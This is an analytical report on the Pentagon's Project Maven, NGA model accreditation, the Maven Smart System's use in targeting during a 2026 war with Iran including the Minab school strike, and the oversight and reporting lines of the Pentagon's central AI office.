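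NGA Maven became a program of record on November 7, 2023, after nine months of work on requirements and approvals, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023). The new status gave it its own budget line, formal requirements and a responsible manager. Formal requirements give testers a standard for deciding whether a model fails. However, NGA chose the software acquisition pathway, which relies mostly on in-house tests, so testing became more formal but no more independent.

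### What NGA added

Sharp promised that NGA would supply "humans who can train the machine, evaluate it and make sense of the output". The agency already employed imagery analysts and set the Defense Department's standards for geospatial intelligence, which combines imagery with information about location. It plans to turn analysts' routine observations into labels and collect more of their feedback on the models. This could address a weakness of the early project, because an experienced analyst can judge better than a bored volunteer whether a blurred shape is a launcher.

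NGA also had the money to label data on a much larger scale. Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024) reported the agency's plan to hire companies for the work. But more labels do not guarantee better tests. A million images of tanks in summer cannot show how a model will perform in winter, and almost any model will look better than it is if the test images come from the same places as the training images.

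On August 30, 2024, Sharp's successor, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a pilot program for computer vision and generative AI, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, which he hoped would lead to common standards across the department. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reports that he linked the program to positive identification, the duty to be sure what a target is, and warned that an error might require "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation".

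According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". It is therefore closer to reviewing how a program tests its models than to repeating the tests. By May 2025 the agency had evaluation criteria and a standard model card, which describes a model and its performance. It had accredited two models, one from Maven and one from another intelligence organization.

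NGA thus wrote the standard, ran the accreditation and owned one of the first two models to pass. Imagery specialists may find faults that general software testers would miss, and a common format lets a buyer compare models. But an outside examiner would have less reason to pass Maven. By the criterion drawn from Meyer and Rowan's theory, the most useful evidence would be that NGA had rejected a model or approved one only for certain terrain.

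The pilot may also owe something to Whitworth. Kraus notes that Whitworth, who began leading NGA in 2022, had been a pointed skeptic of Maven but was fully convinced of its value within a few years. A skeptical director might have demanded similar standards whichever office ran Maven. His change of mind could mean that the models improved, that he gained a stake in the program once he was responsible for it, or both.

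NGA aims to supply models to the services for use on autonomous systems. In an armed system that selects its own targets, no analyst would remove the false alerts, so a model with a threshold suited to searching could be dangerous. Accreditation might give the service a written record of where the model works, if NGA passes on the results with the software. It would not replace the weapon's own operational tests or the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

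### The classified evaluation

On September 9, 2024, the inspectors general of the Defense Department and NGA announced a joint review. Its objective, according to DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024), was to assess how effectively NGA had integrated Maven into its operations and "fielded the technology to DoD mission areas". This question was broader than the one about contracts in 2022, and closer to what a commander would need to know.

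The inspectors general finished their *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* on February 10, 2026. DoD OIG, also called Department of War OIG, lists the report as classified, with no redacted version. Its website entry for the report records a single recommendation, which is also classified and still open. This could mean that the evaluators found little wrong or that they found one serious fault. On June 29, 2026, the office announced its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, which will check unfinished recommendations from five reports, including this one.

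Maven's secrecy began before the move to NGA. Under the Pentagon staff, the project was already exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the 2019 evaluation was classified. The technical gains are also hard to credit to the move, because NGA had supplied data to Maven's developers since 2017 and the team was already retraining models for Ukraine in 2022, before the agency took charge. The founding memo had also called for fitting the technology into programs of record, so some transfer was likely whoever led the project.

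The original team and NGA differ more clearly in the kinds of error they could detect. The original team put unfinished models in front of troops, who could unplug them, and it learned quickly when a tool was useless. NGA has the analysts and labeled imagery to find subtler errors, such as a model confusing two types of launcher, and written requirements to judge those errors against. But it is harder for a dissatisfied unit to disconnect a model that supplies detections to dozens of other tools, and the model's errors may reach people who do not know which version produced them.

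The joint review also complicates the prediction that secret programs go uncorrected until a leak or disaster. DefenseScoop quotes the Defense Department inspector general's spokesperson saying that the office started the review itself, based on its continuing assessment of the department's risks. This is "police patrol" oversight, in which overseers look for problems without waiting for an alarm. If the follow-up finds that NGA changed or withdrew a model because of the recommendation, that will be evidence that oversight can work inside a classified program, though the public may not learn of the finding.

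## The Maven Smart System: from field trials to program of record

Officers use the Maven Smart System, Palantir's map software, to turn detections from NGA's models into strikes. Although the models had moved into NGA, an intelligence agency, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the agency on March 9, 2026, to hand its responsibilities for the software to CDAO, the Pentagon's central AI office. The order came nine days into a war with Iran in which the military relied heavily on the system.

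### From detection to strike

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* pieces together how the software works from public demonstrations, Katrina Manson's book and unpublished Palantir documents. Suppose a drone films a missile launcher beside a road. A computer-vision model recognizes the launcher, and a yellow box appears around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst accepts or rejects the label, and can check it against radar, intercepted signals or older images on the same map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024.

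An accepted detection enters a queue of possible targets. People then have to establish that the launcher is a lawful target and decide how urgent it is. The software lists the aircraft and ground launchers that could hit the target and ranks them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. A user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same interface. When Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, demonstrated the system in March 2026, he said that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems and that people moved detections between them by hand.

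A person therefore acts at least three times, to confirm the object, choose the weapon and order the strike. In the version that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used, a strike request also went up the chain of command for approval. People make these decisions because military doctrine and commanders' rules require it, and the engineers designed the software to fit those requirements. CSIS describes what users can do at each step, but not which checks the software enforces.

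In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, a former senior defense official said that a platform for sharing information is "fundamentally different" from one that commands forces, and that program-of-record status could encourage the military to use Maven for command. CJADC2, or Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services.

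Language models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude, have added another kind of output to Maven. According to CSIS, they can find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. These outputs are harder to test than image recognition. Testers can check a yellow box against a labeled photograph, but experienced officers may disagree about whether a proposed plan is good.

### The 18th Airborne Corps exercises

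The Army first assigned an intelligence brigade to work with Project Maven. Cukor, the project's chief, was more interested in connecting intelligence to operations, and he found allies in the 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how he worked with the corps's artillery specialist, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, and its commander, General Michael Kurilla. As a result of the change of direction, money that the intelligence community had expected to spend on analysis went to an artillery project.

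The corps developed the software through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. One evening in 2020, at the corps's base in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, as OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts. Later exercises began with simulations and worked up to live fire at practice targets.

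Developers had 90 days to build a new version, test it, collect comments and release it, and the corps timed its exercises to match. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them the software and noted what annoyed them. Probasco quotes one soldier's early verdict on AI for artillery, reported by Bloomberg: "This s--- don't work." When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm worse, they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when accuracy fell.

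Flexible contracts made these quick changes possible. About 70 percent of the funding came through an Army Research Laboratory announcement that invited research proposals, so O'Callaghan could set goals for each cycle without writing fixed requirements. At least 21 companies took part. The program sometimes gave two of them the same task and compared the results, and the main contractor, ECS Federal, could drop a company that performed poorly. Some companies started before they had a signed contract or worked at a loss, which small startups could rarely afford.

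These exercises came closer to operational testing than many formal programs do in their early years. Ordinary soldiers used the software for its real purpose, and the planners knew where the practice targets were, so they could count mistakes, which is seldom possible in war. But the people running the exercises also wanted the system to succeed. The contractor MORSE ran continuous testing, but it answered to Maven's chief. Kurilla judged progress by how efficiently the corps could find and hit targets. That is a better measure than the number of software features delivered, but efficiency can improve even when a headquarters is hitting the wrong targets.

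### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco's best-known finding is that the corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco describes the earlier cell as widely considered the most efficient in American military history.

The research team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The corps was a formal partner in the project and shared data from the system. The partnership gave the researchers unusual access, but also meant that much of the evidence came from people with reason to be proud of the work.

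The study does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets handled per hour, the time spent on each one, or some other measure. It also gives no source for either staffing figure, and the two headcounts may not cover the same jobs. The 2003 cell worked in a war, with an enemy who hid and civilians nearby, while the corps was firing at practice targets with the developers in the room. The comparison is good evidence that the software removes a great deal of clerical work, but it provides little evidence about whether 20 people would make as few mistakes as 2,000.

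Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. That time would have to cover checking the image, consulting other sources, considering civilians and choosing a weapon. It may be plenty when the target is a tank alone in a desert.

### Contracts and users

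Kurilla later led Central Command and took elements of the Maven system with him, according to C4ISRNET. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir, worth up to $480 million, to cover five combatant commands at first. A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, citing expected demand. Both figures are spending limits that reflect what officials expected, not what Palantir received.

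The number of users grew faster, from 20,000 in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September 22. James Mazol, a senior research and engineering official, gave the last two figures at a conference, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). On October 1, the Marine Corps extended access to authorized personnel at every level of the commands its license covers, as reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

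The number of accounts includes both people who choose targets and people who track fuel or spare parts. It still suggests that the software is useful, since staff officers tend to avoid tools that waste their time. But growth on this scale also changes how errors are discovered. In the corps exercises, soldiers who distrusted a detection could ask an engineer sitting beside them, which most of the 100,000 users cannot do.

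### What Feinberg ordered

In a four-page memo of March 9, Feinberg told the department to make the system a program of record by the end of September. That status would put it in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. The memo contained almost two dozen instructions. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* quotes several from a copy the outlet obtained.

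A new program office in CDAO was to take over the system's administration, oversight and support from NGA, within 30 days according to CSIS. CDAO already paid for the licenses and managed the functions that work with text. Putting the software under one office makes it easier to tell who should fix a fault, although NGA still makes the image-recognition models.

The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, was to take over from NGA as the authorizing official for the system and its commercial cloud. CDAO also reports to Michael. Before the change, the official who had to accept the security risk worked outside the organization that paid for the licenses. Afterward, the same under secretary would be responsible both for delivering the software quickly and for deciding whether it was safe to connect. This should shorten disputes over security, but some of those disputes might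 have been useful.

All contracts for the Maven Smart System were to move to an existing Army enterprise agreement, which would also cover later purchases. A single agreement can reduce paperwork and help the government negotiate lower prices. It also makes the Army's contracting staff responsible for enforcing terms for commands around the world. If those commands want Palantir to report errors in a certain way, someone has to write that requirement into the Army's orders.

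Feinberg wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear lines of accountability. No standard, permitted error rate or outside tester is named in the published passages of the memo or in later statements by officials, and program-of-record status does not automatically bring any of them. If CDAO uses the software acquisition pathway, as NGA did for its models, DOT&E will again have no automatic role.

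Michael's office could change the timetable if any part of the transition would "negatively impact delivery" of the system to troops. This makes sense in wartime, when a badly handled transfer could leave a headquarters without its map. The reported instructions include no similar rule for holding back a release that fails a test.

CDAO was to run the program only until Feinberg approved a broader plan for CJADC2. Michael had to consider whether to appoint a manager for all CJADC2 work and whether to move the system to a new CJADC2 program office as its "permanent home". DefenseScoop's *DOD maps out plan for new enterprise command-and-control program office, C2 suite* describes an earlier version of the idea, in which a new office would have merged the software with another CDAO product.

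### Whether the Pentagon met the deadline

Public reporting through late November 2026 does not establish whether the system became a program of record on time. In August, a Pentagon official said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). Mazol and Stanley spoke publicly about the system's growth eight days before the deadline, but Harper's report of the event does not mention a completed transition. The Pentagon asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to expand access in fiscal 2027, which shows what the department intends, but an enacted budget line would be much better evidence of the transition.

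The permanent home is also undecided, as far as the public record shows. In August the department named Army Colonel Molly Solsbury as program director within CDAO. By November she no longer held the job, according to an anonymous source cited in Vincent (2026), *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who held it. CDAO, by then renamed the Super Intelligence Office, had also removed all but its two most senior officials from its website.

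Moving the program out of an intelligence agency has not made it more visible so far, which is awkward for a reform that promised clear accountability. The Pentagon cited operational security when asked about the transfer, and NGA referred questions back to the Pentagon. More visibility might have been expected, since Total Information Awareness became much harder to follow after it moved into an intelligence agency.

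### Light structure, security and a single supplier

Probasco, a former Navy officer, told DefenseScoop that Maven became "unbelievably successful because it has very little structure", and doubted that it would have grown as it did if it had become a program of record earlier. She thought the new status was unnecessary in itself but useful as a signal to the services, which do not usually organize training and maintenance for a system until it is a formal program. She worried that the formalities might now stifle the innovation that had made Maven popular.

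The history of the exercises partly supports her, since a fixed requirement written in 2018 for an intelligence brigade would probably have kept the software from reaching the artillery. But the term "light structure" is misleading, because the corps had a strict 90-day routine with regular exercises, demanding users and a contractor hired to test. A command that only receives an account gets the software this routine produced but may not take part in it. The case for formal testing therefore gets stronger as the system spreads, even if such testing would have done harm at the start.

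The former senior official who distinguished information-sharing from command favored one manager for CJADC2 because it would add accountability that "seems to have been missing". A former official also suspected that the hurried transition had left security flaws in the classified system, but did not report a known one. Northern Command and Transportation Command told DefenseScoop that they had no concerns about the transition. Former officials found the Pentagon's silence hard to defend because Secretary Hegseth was posting videos of strikes on Iran while his department cited secrecy to avoid questions about who managed the software.

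Dependence on Palantir is easier to document. The company began as a subcontractor to ECS Federal and later became its equal partner. At that time, the program sometimes had two developers competing to design the interface. The department now buys the interface and the workflow from Palantir alone. The former senior official warned that if the software becomes the main platform for CJADC2, it "would lock them in for a decade".

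The Marine Corps says that the department owns the system's data and interfaces, and Palantir's software can accept detections from other companies' models. Both would help a future competitor, but switching would still mean retraining 100,000 users and rewriting the procedures that commands have built around the product. The department also has fewer older systems to fall back on. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that the software had replaced "six, eight, ten" others. After a dispute with Anthropic, Michael said the department would never again be "single-threaded" on one language model. A dispute with Palantir would be harder to recover from, because the language models run inside its software.

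Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group POGO, raised a different concern about the closeness of Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, to the vice president. She urged a closer look at such ties but did not show that they influenced the decision, and demand from the commands would be enough to explain it.

### The war with Iran

The war began on February 28, 2026. American forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what had been possible before. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Senior officials said the software helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

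CSIS writes that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error counts to support this. It omits fairly basic figures, such as how many proposed targets officers rejected and how many strikes hit something other than what officers expected. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 13 wrong targets in a campaign of 13,000 targets.

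Speed did not settle the war either. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His criticism is of the people who set the goals, and it fits Wilson's theory that managers rely on what they can observe, because a headquarters can count targets every evening but may wait months to learn whether hitting them helped.

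### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to CNN reporting carried by KEYT, while a later Bloomberg investigation put the number of children killed at 123 or more.

OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that by March 11 a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation. Officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied, according to New York Times reporting summarized by Futurism. Investigators were also asking whether AI had contributed, but officials told the Times that the cause was human error. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued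 that the findings showed a violation of the laws of war that went beyond "a blameless mistake".

Later reports explained why the old data was still in use. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, but the strike's planners missed it because the military's databases were not connected. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer who did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt that the building was part of the neighboring military base. Semafor's experts did not know whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

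Sources conflict on the Maven Smart System's role in the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered functions. In September, however, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review had listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, reduces these causes to AI alone in its headline, although its text describes a series of failures. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026), a summary for the Ukrainian magazine Focus, names Maven as the AI system that the Pentagon had used.

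These accounts are compatible, since people may have entered the wrong information years earlier and others may then have placed too much trust in a fast, tidy display of it. But nobody outside the investigation can confirm this. The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that further review was needed because the failures went back years and involved several layers. The Pentagon had still not published the findings in early July (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026), and on July 13 members of Congress demanded their release (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The public still does not know whether the software proposed the school as a target, displayed a warning that someone overlooked, or played no part in choosing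 it.

If the reports about the data are right, a more accurate image detector would not have prevented the strike. A model can correctly detect a building without identifying it as a school. To catch this kind of fault, testers would have to give a trained crew the real databases with some outdated entries added, and count how many the crew noticed at wartime speed. The test would need cooperation from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the records, as well as NGA, CDAO and the command that orders the strikes. In the published parts of his memo, Feinberg does not assign anyone to run such a test.

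## The Pentagon's central AI office and its changing reporting lines

Since 2018 the Pentagon's central AI organization, now called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), has reported first to the chief information officer, then to the deputy secretary, and since August 2025 to the under secretary for research and engineering. About seven months after that last change, CDAO took charge of the Maven Smart System. Most military AI systems belong to other offices, though, so CDAO has to persuade those offices to test them well, which might be easier with a high-ranking superior.

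### From the chief information officer to the deputy secretary

In a memo of June 27, 2018, the Pentagon put its new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) under the chief information officer, who manages the department's computers and networks. The center's job was to move AI from research into operational use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), most of its first projects had little to do with combat, such as predicting when equipment would need maintenance and helping after disasters. The first director was Jack Shanahan, an Air Force general who had led Project Maven.

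The center had to coordinate AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year. This let it follow the most expensive work, but a command could spend $14 million a year on a targeting map without coming under the rule. Even above the threshold, coordinating a project gave the center less influence than paying for it would have.

The reporting line moved up on December 8, 2021, when Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of CDAO, which would report directly to her. The deputy secretary is the department's second-ranking official and usually runs its daily operations. CDAO merged the center with the chief data officer's staff, a team of software engineers called the Defense Digital Service, and the office behind Advana, the department's main data-analysis platform. It began work on February 1, 2022. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting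 AI’* (2025) points out that CDAO had authority over policy, research and purchasing, which the department normally divides among three under secretaries. The merger left one line of authority split, because the chief data officer worked with CDAO but by law still reported through the chief information officer.

| Period | Superior | Money | Policy | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAIC, from 2018 | Chief information officer, then the deputy secretary | Coordinated AI projects above $15 million a year | Planned how AI would move into use | Had a legal duty to keep evaluating AI capabilities |
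| CDAO, February 2022 to August 2025 | Deputy secretary | Bought and ran its own shared systems | Led AI strategy and policy for the department | Wrote guidance and a voluntary toolkit |
| CDAO, since August 2025 | Under secretary for research and engineering | Sets the usage and impact metrics that guide future funding | Must align existing AI policy with the 2026 strategy | Still writes guidance, but a board under its superior can waive rules that are not in law |

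The powers that the Congressional Research Service lists for the office do not include stopping a service from fielding a system that tested badly.

### A charter 29 months late

Hicks gave CDAO and the department's administrative office until June 1, 2022 to issue a charter setting out CDAO's authority. Two years later they had only a draft, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The evaluators had planned to examine both how CDAO made policy and how it bought AI, but considered the policy gaps so important that they left purchasing for a possible later evaluation.

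Officials blamed the delay on how much coordination a charter required and on a shortage of staff to publish policies. CDAO and the chief information officer's staff both told the evaluators that the lack of policy had caused confusion about CDAO's role. A service unsure whether it had to follow CDAO's advice on testing could consult Hicks's memos, but there was no charter. Still, people from 44 defense organizations met in March and May 2024 to work out how to measure progress on the department's AI strategy.

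CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the evaluators' recommendations, but it gave them a finished plan for carrying out the strategy. It issued the charter in November 2024, the month the evaluation came out. A companion directive on what the services and agencies must do is still unfinished. Officials told GAO in August 2026 that they expected to complete it by April 2027.

CDAO therefore had no charter for 33 of the 42 months it spent under the deputy secretary. Reporting directly to the Pentagon's second-ranking official did not get even this basic document through the department's procedures on time, so the reporting line may matter less than either side assumed in their 2025 debate.

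### What CDAO wrote and what the services had to do

In June 2022 CDAO issued the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan with 64 lines of effort meant to put the department's five ethical principles into practice. Under those principles, AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A governable system, for example, lets people detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

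CDAO also produced a voluntary Responsible AI Toolkit, which project teams can use to check their work against the principles and track improvements. A common vocabulary followed in 2023 so that offices could describe AI in the same terms. CDAO inherited a platform for developing AI, the Joint Common Foundation, and merged key parts of it into Advana. By September 2025, CDAO had stopped supporting the Joint Common Foundation and told GAO that users had adopted alternatives.

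Three offices inside CDAO share the Responsible AI work, according to GAO. The Responsible AI Division handles assessment, testing and monitoring. The Policy Branch runs "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare a particular use of AI with existing policy to find gaps and risks. The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from across the department.

The services and agencies do most of the remaining work with their own money and staff. A 2023 strategy also lets them judge how mature their own AI work is and carry out its instructions accordingly, so an office with weak testing can set itself a slower schedule.

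CDAO can advise the command to test the launcher-finding tool in snow and can supply a method, but the command has to find winter images, take analysts off other work and decide whether to delay the release. In the earlier model of fielding decisions, CDAO's help makes the test slightly easier to run, but the command loses no more than before if it fields a bad tool, so an eager command may still skip the test. To change that, CDAO would have to pay for the test or be able to block the release.

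There are practical reasons to leave testing to the services. A submarine force knows better than a Pentagon office which mistakes would endanger its crews. The Responsible AI Division also has only ten authorized positions for 378 reported uses of AI, or about 38 uses per position. It had three people in February 2026, which works out to 126 uses each.

### GAO's review of October 2026

GAO reviewed Responsible AI from September 2024 to October 2026. It surveyed ten parts of the department about one selected use of AI each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the five main armed services, the Defense Intelligence Agency, NGA, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command.

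Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps toward doing so, and seven had taken such steps for actual oversight activities. Six had identified operational risks for the selected use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) also reports that four respondents said none of their system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after release, and three did not know whether they would.

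This resembles the pattern Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts, since oversight bodies were more common than identified risks. But GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the department. A difference of three answers could also easily be chance, and the respondents were describing their own systems. The survey would have been more revealing if it had asked for an example of a release delayed because of a Responsible AI review.

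Two of the written comments describe obstacles that another committee would not remove. A Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified networks, where many of the most dangerous uses are likely to be. An Air Force respondent said companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models. A service cannot fully check whether a model's training data covered snow if the vendor will not describe the data.

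A 2023 memo authorized the ten Responsible AI positions at CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. In February 2026, officials reported that only three were filled and thought the office was unlikely to fill more during its restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the 2022 plan were still incomplete. That count is only a rough measure of progress because the efforts vary widely in difficulty. One of the first that the services and agencies finished, for example, was choosing officials to lead the work.

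The department's main forum for these problems, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that CDAO officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own system of AI governance and had trouble finding out what others did. The council still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

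Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's CSET told Oliverio that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI." If he is right, the vacancies are a problem for commanders as well as ethicists, because the same tests show whether a tool is dangerous and whether it works.

GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed by email. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations, including one that CDAO set a timeline for fully defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department said in 2024 that it would need more money to do this, and as of September 2025 GAO had received no further information.

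### The argument over the 2025 move

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Feinberg gave the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, "authority, direction, and control" over CDAO. He wanted one official in charge of AI strategy, development and use, and closer links between researchers and the forces that would use their work, according to a copy of the memo quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise*.

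Shanahan, by then retired, told Breaking Defense that moving an office out from under the deputy secretary to elsewhere in the Pentagon sends a message that is "loud and clear: This isn’t a priority." He also worried that CDAO might lose its connections to the combatant commands, which had tried out its software. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, thought that "demoting AI" was risky unless the services were already adopting it quickly on their own. The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion" and compared it to the case of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. That unit had also spent time under the research and engineering office, and senior officials reportedly felt that this had limited its influence. Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary.

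A defense official replied that the change would add no layers of review and would help AI move "from laboratory to battlefield". CDAO (2025) announced that the change would speed up the department's transformation. In May 2026 CDAO's acting principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made AI more prominent. He said CDAO no longer had to maintain its own business office and could concentrate on delivering software. Mapes was unlikely to tell an interviewer that his office had lost status, but the saving he described is specific and plausible.

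The dates do not clearly support either account. The Responsible AI council stopped meeting while CDAO still reported to the deputy secretary, so the move cannot have caused the lapse. The council met again in August 2025, the month of the move. Michael might deserve some credit for that, but so might GAO, whose survey on Responsible AI ran from June 12 to August 14, the day Feinberg signed his memo. CDAO may also have finished the work that had crowded out the meetings.

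GAO updated its case summaries for the ten uses of AI until March 2026, but respondents answered its survey while CDAO still reported to the deputy secretary. The four systems with no matching requirements and the three with uncertain monitoring therefore reflect the reporting line Shanahan preferred.

The vacancies are better evidence for the critics. Senior leaders and technical staff had been leaving CDAO for months before August 2025, so the move did not start the losses. But CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to replace people while the office restructured after the move. The reorganization therefore seems to have prolonged the shortage.

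There is also little evidence of the promised speed. Feinberg gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy, but Hegseth did not sign one until January 9, 2026, 148 days after the memo. Michael may have delivered a draft earlier. Feinberg also wanted recommendations by the end of 2025 for updating CDAO's charter, and officials were still coordinating the update in August 2026.

The number of people using Maven is a rough measure of delivery. It quadrupled between March 2024 and May 2025, then grew about fivefold by September 2026, doubling roughly every seven months in both periods. These figures don't rule out that the move helped, because a war raised demand in the second period, while growth usually gets harder as a system spreads. They do show that rapid growth began under the old arrangement and that the commands did not lose interest after the move, which Shanahan had feared might happen.

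### The January 2026 strategy

In his strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth treats military AI as a race. He orders the Defense Department, which also calls itself the Department of War, to build an "AI-first" force and assigns CDAO to support seven "pace-setting projects", from drone swarms to office software. He also tells the department to consider moving too slowly a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI behavior that doesn't fully match what people want.

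CDAO gained the power to order offices to release their data to cleared users with a valid purpose. An office that refuses a request must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. The strategy contains no similar rule for an office that refuses to test. But because test results are data, CDAO could use its power over data to collect error rates from across the department and compare them. No official has yet announced a plan to do so.

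The strategy also affects what offices gain by fielding a system early. CDAO must measure how quickly the pace-setting projects deploy, how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions. Funding increases will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. Hegseth thus ordered the kind of measure that Wilson's theory expects offices to choose anyway. CDAO's measure of mission impact could reward careful testing if it accounts for wrongly identified targets, but if it counts only targets processed, an office that spends two months looking for errors will fall behind one that does not.

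Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible obstacles to fielding, along with contracting, hiring and security approvals. He told Michael to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. The board cannot waive DOT&E's duty to oversee the testing of major programs, because Congress enacted it. The Responsible AI plan is department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. It is less clear whether the board could waive the senior review of autonomous weapons, since Directive 3000.09 leaves that decision to the deputy secretary.

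Michael thus supervises the office that writes guidance on testing AI, is responsible for how fast AI reaches troops, and oversees a board that can remove requirements. This arrangement could help testers get range time, since the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026) groups CDAO with the Test Resource Management Center, which looks after the department's test ranges. But if CDAO's testers want to delay a project that Michael is trying to speed up, they now have to take the dispute to him before it can reach the deputy secretary.

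Another order requires CDAO to arrange for troops to get new commercial models within 30 days of public release. Keeping an old model can also be dangerous, since a newer one may make fewer mistakes. Automated tests can finish in hours, but a trial with ordinary crews might take six weeks and would end after the model was in use.

Some parts of the strategy could improve testing, though none of them requires anyone to record how often the AI was wrong. One of the seven projects, Ender's Foundry, will build AI-enabled simulations, and testers of air defense systems have long needed simulators to reproduce crowded skies. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding, so more units will probably try the tools before a war. Hegseth also wants developers to get feedback from operators within days, much as developers did in the 18th Airborne Corps.

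### A new meaning for Responsible AI

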